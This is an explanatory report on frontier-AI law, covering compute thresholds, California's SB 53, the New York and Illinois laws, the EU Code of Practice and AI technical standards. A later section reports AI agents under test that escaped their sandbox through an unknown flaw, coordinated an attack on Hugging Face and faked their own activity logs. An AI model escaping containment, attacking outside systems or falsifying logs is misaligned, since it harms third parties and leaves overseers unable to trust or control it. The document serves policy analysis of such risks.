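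The true number is probably higher than three, since leading developers now rarely publish the figures needed for an estimate. Epoch's data has no compute estimate for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or most other leading models of 2026. CSIS concludes from the public estimates that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, but a developer's duties depend on how much compute it used, whether or not outsiders can estimate it. Anthropic, which is not on the CSIS list, already has a framework for complying with these laws.

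Many more models exceed the EU threshold. Epoch lists 33, though it gives no numerical estimate for eight of them, and it could not rule out another 22. Its list seems to stop in mid-2025. CSIS's count in May 2026 was lower, at about 18, presumably because it left out models without a numerical estimate. More than 300 models had probably passed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 by May 2025.

Forecasters expect the number of models above compute thresholds to rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. For the EU threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Both forecasts depend heavily on how fast training compute grows. According to Epoch AI, the compute used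 in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or tenfold about every 17 months.

Not every new model is larger than the last. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times the size of its predecessor. Continuing that trend would have required about 10^27 operations to train GPT-5. Epoch's speculative estimate is 6.6 × 10^25, which would put GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, below California's threshold.

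### Why lawmakers chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an early case for using training compute in regulation, argues that compute is the best single measure available for identifying models that deserve scrutiny, but that regulators should use it only as a first filter, not to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Developers have to plan large training runs and reserve the chips, so they know in advance roughly how much compute they will use. Nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until training has at least begun. A compute threshold can therefore trigger a risk assessment before the run starts, whereas governments used to learn of new models only when companies announced them or chose to give notice, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. The threshold also spares small firms, because few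 companies can afford a frontier training run. Those companies do only one or two a year.

SB 53 makes these advantages criteria for any revision of its definitions. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. Compute meets the first two criteria better than the third. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no law yet provides an independent technical check that a developer has reported its compute correctly.

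### Why compute can mislead

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is an increasingly poor guide to what a model can do. Sara Hooker made this objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Epoch AI's data provides an example. Its capability score, which combines many tests, is 150 for GPT-5 and 129 for a late-2024 version of GPT-4o.

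| Model | Release | Estimated compute | Score (uncertainty range) | Above the EU threshold? | Above California's? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147.1 (144.7–153.7) | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 (146.9–156.9) | No | No |

Grok 4 used about 50 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yet their scores are too close to show which is more capable. DeepSeek's model is only 3 per cent below the EU threshold, so a small error in the estimate could put it above. Still, it used about a quarter of the compute of GPT-4o, a much weaker model that is over the threshold. These are a few selected models, and across many models more compute does tend to bring higher scores. But developers keep finding ways to train more efficiently, and a fixed threshold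 does not adjust for this.

Distillation can make a small model powerful by letting it benefit from compute used for another model. SB 53 counts the compute for a model's original training and later modifications, but has no explicit rule for the compute used for a separate "teacher" model. CSIS doubts that naming distillation in a statute would solve the problem, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful.

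A developer or user can also spend compute after training, by letting a model reason for longer or try a task many times. If a model breaks into a test network on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, with no change in training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 when it can reason at length or make repeated attempts. The EU's threshold does not count compute spent after training. *Beyond Training* still supports using thresholds to screen models during training, but not to govern what happens afterwards.

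A company that removes the safeguards from somebody else's frontier model with a little fine-tuning would probably have no duties under SB 53, because a person counts as a frontier developer only if they use, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model counts as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute. For the model with 400 billion parameters, that would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far more than anyone needs to remove safeguards. The problem is worst for models with open weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because anyone can download and modify them and the developer cannot take them back.

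Lawmakers can change the threshold, but it is not obvious whether they should raise or lower it. Larger training runs are a reason to raise it, so that the law keeps covering only a few exceptional models, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions a proposal to raise the EU's to 10^26. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. Raising the EU threshold now would remove the presumption for GPT-5, if Epoch's estimate is right, and leave DeepSeek-V4-Pro even further below it. The Commission's power to designate individual models seems better, because it can cover a small but dangerous model without covering hundreds of harmless ones. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". An early draft of SB 53 included a weaker version of the Commission's power, which let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers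 if the legislature agreed, but the final act has no such procedure.

### Capability and company size as triggers

A law could ignore compute and apply when a model can do something dangerous, such as help an untrained person make a pathogen. This targets the danger directly and would cover an efficient small model. But someone has to test the model first, and a developer that owes no duties until a test shows danger has a reason not to test hard. The results may also be ambiguous, and they come only after the developer has built the model. A capability trigger therefore works best as a second stage, after a simpler rule has determined who must run the tests. SB 53 works roughly this way, since large developers above the compute threshold must set their own capability thresholds and describe how they test for them.

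Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for regulating the company instead of the model. A company's security, internal culture and use of unreleased models affect safety whichever model it is training, and its size does not change when engineers find a more efficient training method. Revenue is easy to audit, but a revenue threshold can miss well-funded start-ups. For example, a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a model using more than 10^26 operations and have only SB 53's lighter duties.

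A threshold based on research spending would cover that laboratory. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law suggested covering companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in annual research or capital spending. Michigan's bill also uses spending, but only on computing. A research-spending threshold would need rules on what counts as AI research, because a company could otherwise move some of the work to contractors or other departments. Like a revenue threshold, it would also miss a cheap but dangerous model from a small firm. Combining a spending threshold with a power to designate individual models would address both gaps.

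### Two definitions of large-scale harm

Developers that meet a law's triggers must deal with the dangers covered by its definition of harm. The three state definitions are virtually identical (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), while the EU's is much broader and contains no numbers.

| | Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | Systemic risk (EU) |
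| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic test | A foreseeable and material risk that developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm | A risk specific to the most advanced general-purpose capabilities that can spread at scale and has a significant impact on the EU market |
| People harmed | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | No figure; covers public health, safety and security |
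| Damage | More than $1 billion in property, not counting falls in share prices | No figure; covers fundamental rights and society as a whole |
| Number of incidents | All the harm must come from one incident | No such limit |
| What the model does | Gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades control | No fixed list |
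| Exclusions | Includes information already public in similar form and lawful federal activity | None in the definition |

Summaries of the state laws often give the threshold as 50 deaths, but serious injuries count too, and property damage alone can be enough.

Suppose the untrained attacker from the earlier example uses a frontier model to help shut down a hospital's network for a week. The staff divert ambulances, nobody is hurt, and repairs cost $40 million. That is far below the $1 billion threshold in the state laws, but even $2 billion in damage would probably not qualify, because a person directed the attack. When a person uses a model as a tool, the state definitions apply only if the model helps with a weapon of mass destruction. For a cyberattack to qualify, the model must have acted with no meaningful human oversight. If the attacker gave one instruction and the model did everything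 else, a court would have to decide whether that instruction counted as meaningful oversight.

In the EU, a provider of a model with systemic risk must report "serious incidents", which according to CSIS include serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to property. The hospital attack would probably qualify. It might not count as a disruption of critical infrastructure, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious, and the hospital recovered within a week.

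| Incident in which nobody is hurt | Reportable under the state laws? | Reportable in the EU? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A person uses a model to shut down one hospital | No | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach |
| A model acting alone destroys property worth $1.2 billion in one attack | Yes | Yes |
| A thief copies a model's weights | No | Probably, as a cybersecurity breach |
| A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test | Only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Unclear unless one of the listed harms follows |

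The state laws treat the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. This is the hardest of their omissions to defend, because a report would be most useful to the authorities before anyone has used the stolen weights. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have required a report if the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt.

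## The duty to publish and follow a safety plan

A developer that crosses the thresholds in California, New York or Illinois must write a safety framework, publish it and follow it. The statutes list the topics the framework must cover, and the developer decides what to promise on each. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect a year later, so nearly all experience with these requirements so far comes from California.

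### What California requires

The California Legislature requires a large frontier developer to describe its approach to ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them;
3. applying safeguards in light of those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
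5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework;
7. protecting unreleased model weights from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. organising itself so that staff carry all this out;
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that get round oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. If it does, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years.

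A developer must publish a transparency report no later than the release of a new or substantially changed frontier model. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their framework. They can put all this in the *system card*, the technical document that developers commonly publish with a new model.

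A model that stays inside the company needs no such report, because under the act a model is deployed only when third parties can use it for something other than developing or evaluating it. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer instead sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The act sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a reporting duty of this kind rewards a company for assessing less, since it then has less to report.

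Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes the confidential channel for both incident reports and internal-use summaries. An incident report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use.

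SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Without this ban, publication would be of little use, because a developer could promise careful testing and then describe tests it never ran.

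Employees are the most likely to notice such a lie. The act protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

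These rules don't cover an engineer who trains models but has no safety role. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of the law, but a worrying experiment may not breach any law.

### New York, Illinois and the European Code

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the June 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act prohibited releasing any frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Hochul proposed replacing nearly all of the act with California's text. The compromise, which became law through amendments in March 2026, dropped the prohibition but kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and created a dedicated office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file disclosure statements with that office and pay its running costs.

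Illinois SB 315 follows the same pattern. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Arnold and Llerena find that the three laws define a critical safety incident identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two. Illinois differs mainly in requiring an outside evaluation.

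The European Union created a similar duty in a different way. Article 55 of the AI Act obliges the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure, but gives little detail on how. Thirteen independent experts wrote that detail into the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025 after nearly 1,000 companies, academics, civil-society groups and others contributed. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

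A provider that signs the chapter must analyse at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it builds scenarios of how the harm could occur, tests the model and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the estimate with measurable limits it set beforehand, and releases the model only if every risk is acceptable. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless the provider cannot find qualified ones or can show that the model is about as safe as one that already complies.

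| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Binding | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary means of meeting binding duties |
| Content of the plan | The developer's "approach" to ten matters | How it handles similar matters, "in detail" | A full risk process, with limits set in advance |
| Who sees the plan | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public gets a summary only in some cases |
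| Report on a new model | Public, by the time of release | Public, by the time of release | To the AI Office, explaining why the risks are acceptable |
| Bar on release | Only if the developer's own plan contains one | Only if the developer's own plan contains one | Yes, if any risk exceeds the provider's own limits |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours where life is in danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours where life is in danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

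The Code requires more of developers than the state laws do, but less public disclosure. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when a model may be riskier than comparable models already on the European market. Otherwise, Europeans may have to trust that the AI Office has read a company's framework, which people in California could read for themselves.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined, and as of January 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed either. Signing does not change what the AI Act requires. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they meet Article 55, while other providers must show this another way and may face closer scrutiny from the Commission.

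### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by an expert group formed after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, explains the idea most fully. It starts from what it calls an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that a legislature acting early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. AI companies hold most of the knowledge needed to write good rules.

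Their answer is to let each company design its own risk management, require it to disclose the plan and the evidence behind it, and give public bodies the means to check these disclosures. Publication lets outsiders compare companies' plans. The legal duty to follow the plan stops a company from quietly abandoning it, as it could with the voluntary commitments of 2023. Over time, the reports should give legislators the evidence they lacked at the start. Several of the people involved have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law: one writer to the Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and an adviser to OpenAI.

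So far SB 53 relies more on trusting developers than on checking on them. It directs the Office of Emergency Services to review the incident reports it receives, but doesn't give the office power to inspect a developer's test records or demand further details. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its framework, but must first learn of the breach. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must build up its capacity to evaluate models and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

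### A developer that writes a weak plan

Suppose a developer sets its threshold for cyberattacks at a model that can disable a national power grid without human help. Its own staff test for this once before each release, and it states publicly that it does not use outside evaluators. A model that can help an untrained person shut down a hospital would be well below the threshold, so the plan would require no safeguards against that.

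The developer has probably complied with SB 53. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. A developer would breach the act by skipping one of the ten matters, but not by addressing all ten poorly. Federal meat inspectors, by contrast, can find a plant in violation for having an inadequate safety plan.

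New York requires a detailed plan, which would make the weakness easier to see but not unlawful. But Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever its plan contains, so the AI Office could object that this plan does neither.

In California, the pressure to write a strong plan has to come from other sources, such as customers, journalists and the company's own staff, who can compare the plan with better ones. SB 53 also leaves a developer's duties under other laws intact, so following a weak plan would not in itself protect the company from a negligence claim. But such a claim comes only after the harm, and a customer who wants the most capable model may not care about the thresholds in its developer's plan.

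### A developer that rewrites its plan before a release

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to commission a six-week outside security test before every release. After a rival launches a better model, the developer deletes the promise on 1 March so that it can release its own model on 2 March. SB 53 requires it to publish a materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change, so the new version need not appear until 31 March, about four weeks after the release.

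The transparency report offers some protection because it must describe outside evaluators' role, so an alert reader might notice on the day of release that nobody had run the promised test. The attorney general could also argue that the old framework, still on the company's website, was misleading or remained binding. The act does not specify which version applies during those 30 days.

Once a developer has published its plan, the act allows it to weaken the plan as long as it does so openly and gives a reason, much as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause. The act does not require the reason to be a good one. The EU Code requires a signatory to fix its limits in advance so that it cannot loosen them to suit a particular release.

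A waiting period would remove most of this problem. California could let a weaker framework apply only to models released at least 30 days after the framework is published, and let stricter ones take effect immediately. Developers would lose some flexibility, and people would argue over which changes count as weaker, but the public would learn of a broken promise before the model's release.

### The first year of published frameworks

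The first public dispute under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect and concerned an unclear safety plan. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this rating required further safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

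OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only when high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It believed the model lacked this ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

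Under SB 53, a developer writes the safety plan it must follow and is the first to interpret it. Courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, which encourages careful drafting. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and its good-faith exemption may help a developer that claims to have followed a vague plan. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little: "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

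The legislature hoped that a legal duty would make frameworks more uniform. It noted in the act that the major developers already published frameworks, but that not all reported consistently or in enough detail. In November 2026, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still treated the right level of detail as an open design question.

Outsiders can read only the frameworks and release reports. According to CalMatters (2025), incident reports can't be obtained through public-records requests, and the copies sent to legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. The state's annual summary of incidents, with names removed, doesn't start until 2027. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

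### When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Bauer-Kahan spoke at a hearing about the most serious incident of the law's first year. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena explain that the researchers had turned off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its public products, and confined the models to a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no internet access. The models ran as *agents*, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. Some agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, and others used a more capable, unreleased model.

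The agents were looking for the answers to the test. They found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Mission Local takes these details from an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. The two groups also found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs.

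Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). KQED reports that Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The attackers gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

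On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

| Critical safety incident | Did the attack qualify? |
| --- | --- |
| Theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No; the damage was far below the statutory figures |
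| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No; OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that every element of the last category was uncertain. The agents might have deceived OpenAI, or might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The exception for tests probably did not apply, because the test was designed to elicit hacking in a closed environment, not deception or an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk was the hardest element to satisfy, because an attack with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties or a loss of $1 billion.

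The August findings change part of this analysis. Faking activity logs is deception on almost any definition, and it directly undermines monitoring. One could also reasonably argue that the incident involved catastrophic risk, since the statutory definition covers both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and hundreds of agents had just done both. But the act requires "materially increased" risk, and one could argue that the attack revealed an existing danger. Snow gave his view 16 days before the investigators published. His office later told Mission Local that the act was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

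In the EU, the attack would more likely have been reportable, as a serious cybersecurity breach. But this is less certain because one of the two models was not yet on the market.

Even if SB 53 had applied, the report could have been a few sentences long. It would not have had to explain how strong the sandbox was, when OpenAI first noticed something wrong or how it planned to resume testing. The public learned some of this only because OpenAI chose to let investigators in, and OpenAI limited their work. They could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregularities in May. They also agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded.

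If the incident was not reportable, the company broke no reporting rule by keeping quiet about it. SB 53 would then have protected an employee who was alarmed in May only if they could show reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. SB 53 addresses similar wrongs, but the complaint's caption cites California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The complaint also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed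 only 27 of these incidents.

The state obtained the larger figure through an investigation, not through the reporting system it had set up a year earlier. Even then, the state alleges in its suit, OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

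### The argument over how much to require

Defenders of SB 53 present it as a beginning. Newsom's office told Mission Local that the act was designed to be updated as threats change, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues call it a critical first step that should not be the last. The act's narrower scope also has a political argument in its favor. SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have imposed duties before training began, annual outside audits and a 72-hour reporting deadline. SB 53 became law, and two other large states copied most of it.

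Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have brought state policy forward by about two years. Nobody can check either claim, but SB 1047's duties would have applied before a model's release, when the attack happened. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now also wants a stricter law and asked California in August to strengthen SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

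The evidence dilemma supports letting developers choose their own safeguards, as SB 53 does, because it is uncertain which safeguards work. That uncertainty is a poor reason to restrict incident reports, since the state would use those reports to reduce it. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials often need the details of an incident to tell whether it involved deception or increased risk, yet the present rule requires developers to provide those details only if it did.

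A wider reporting duty would cover stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and other events that reveal unexpected capabilities or failed safeguards. To limit the reporting work, a company could send a brief notice while it deals with the problem and a full account later, and group less urgent incidents into periodic reports. Regulators would need powers to ask follow-up questions and to revise the list of reportable events as they learn which ones matter. Some reports would have little value, but 80 short notices would be a small burden for a company of OpenAI's size.

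## Technical standards

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, without giving a figure, a test or a list of faults that the system must withstand. The details are supposed to come from *technical standards*, documents in which specialists agree on how to design, test or manage something. Under an approach the EU has used since 1985, legislators write "essential requirements" into a law, and standards bodies work out what they mean for engineers.

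### How a European standard gains legal force

In 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for high-risk AI. It replaced that request in 2025 to match the final Act. The two organisations' joint committee, JTC 21, set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts join it through their national bodies. Seven Commission officials attend as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but do not write them or vote.

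When a draft is ready, anyone can comment on it through a national standards body, a stage known as the *enquiry*. The members then normally hold a formal vote. The finished standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Before doing so, the Commission checks that the standard covers the legal requirements and that its tests are reproducible.

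From then on, a company that follows this *harmonised standard* has a *presumption of conformity*, which means the authorities must accept that its product meets the law unless they can prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, according to the Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*. A company may ignore the standard and show compliance in its own way, but then it has to make the whole argument itself. Makers of biometric systems have a further incentive to apply the harmonised standards in full, because they can then assess their own product instead of needing an outside assessor.

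The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, Article 41 allows the Commission to write *common specifications* itself, which carry the same presumption. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to do so, but said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient.

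### One finished standard and a queue of drafts

By late 2026 one AI standard, EN 18286, had completed this process. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as the first of a suite. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the reference appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A hiring firm that follows EN 18286 can presume that its management system is lawful, but it still has no standard for judging whether the tool is accurate enough.

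| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In force as a harmonised standard |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; enquiry began in May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft; enquiry began on 7 May 2026, eight months late |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft; enquiry began on 28 May 2026, fifteen months late |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft edition dated January 2027 |
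| EN 18229-4 (planned number) | Accuracy | Project started on 4 August 2026 |

The delays in the table are measured against the target dates in the catalogue entries for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) and CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Work on accuracy and robustness is furthest behind. The project page for *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, gives Part 2 the title "Accuracy and robustness" but an abstract about transparency. DIN also lists a newer, separate part on accuracy alone. The committee seems not to have decided which topics each document will cover.

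Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, gives two main reasons for the delay. JTC 21 is one of the largest and most varied European standards committees of recent times, and it has to reach its decisions by consensus. The Commission also asked for standards on matters where no established practice existed. Expertise is short as well, and StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* is a public appeal for specialists to help write that part. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

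CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes exceptional measures that the two organisations took in October 2025. A small group of experts already on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in the enquiry could skip the formal vote. The organisations aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. The standard on accuracy and robustness will miss that date, which leaves less than a year before the postponed high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

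The duties will begin then whether or not the standards are ready. The European Commission had proposed linking the start to the availability of standards or other support, but the final law has fixed dates. That seems the better choice, because companies with experts on the committee could otherwise have delayed their own obligations by drafting slowly.

### International and American standards

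The best-known international standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It describes how a company should manage its AI work by setting a policy, assessing risks, assigning responsibilities, auditing the results and making improvements. An independent body can inspect the company and certify that it meets the standard.

The European Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 could not be used to satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, although adopting it would have saved years, because it had a different aim and a different idea of risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) sets out the two ideas. Standards for managing organisations tend to define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while product-safety standards, like the AI Act, define it as the probability and severity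 of harm. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects qualified women, for example, the vendor could reduce the risk to its own objectives by buying insurance against discrimination claims, but the insurance would not help the women. ISO/IEC 42001 does ask companies to consider effects on individuals and society, so the gap is narrower than this example suggests, but a certificate does not show that a particular product is safe.

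In the United States, the main reference is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. It groups risk management into four functions. A company *governs* by assigning responsibility, *maps* the setting in which it will use a system, *measures* the risks and *manages* the ones that matter most. The framework is voluntary and sets no pass mark, but Levy and Perl call it a de facto global reference.

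NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as the AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The centre tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with their developers, mainly for national security risks, and helps to develop guidelines and measurement methods. It cannot make a developer submit a model or pass a test. Its measurement work may still matter more for standards than another management framework would, because the drafts lack measurement methods more than anything else.

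### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

Statutes can give a voluntary standard legal weight without copying its text. Under California's SB 53, a large developer's safety framework must cover its use of national and international standards, so a developer that writes "we apply the NIST framework" makes a commitment that the attorney general can enforce. A 2025 Texas law instead rewards compliance by protecting a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, provided the company substantially complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or a similar recognised framework.

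Contracts can have the same effect without legislation. A hospital group might buy triage software on condition that the vendor keeps its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. If the vendor loses the certificate, the hospital group can end the contract or claim damages. A government's purchasing conditions can influence a whole market, since few vendors want to maintain a separate product for the state.

Courts may also use a standard as evidence of reasonable care. A developer that ignored the NIST framework would have to explain why in court, but following it would not guarantee a win. In the classic American case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their barges in a storm. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held these owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. Following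 an AI standard that fell behind good practice would likewise give a developer only weak protection.

### Robustness as a procedure and as a result

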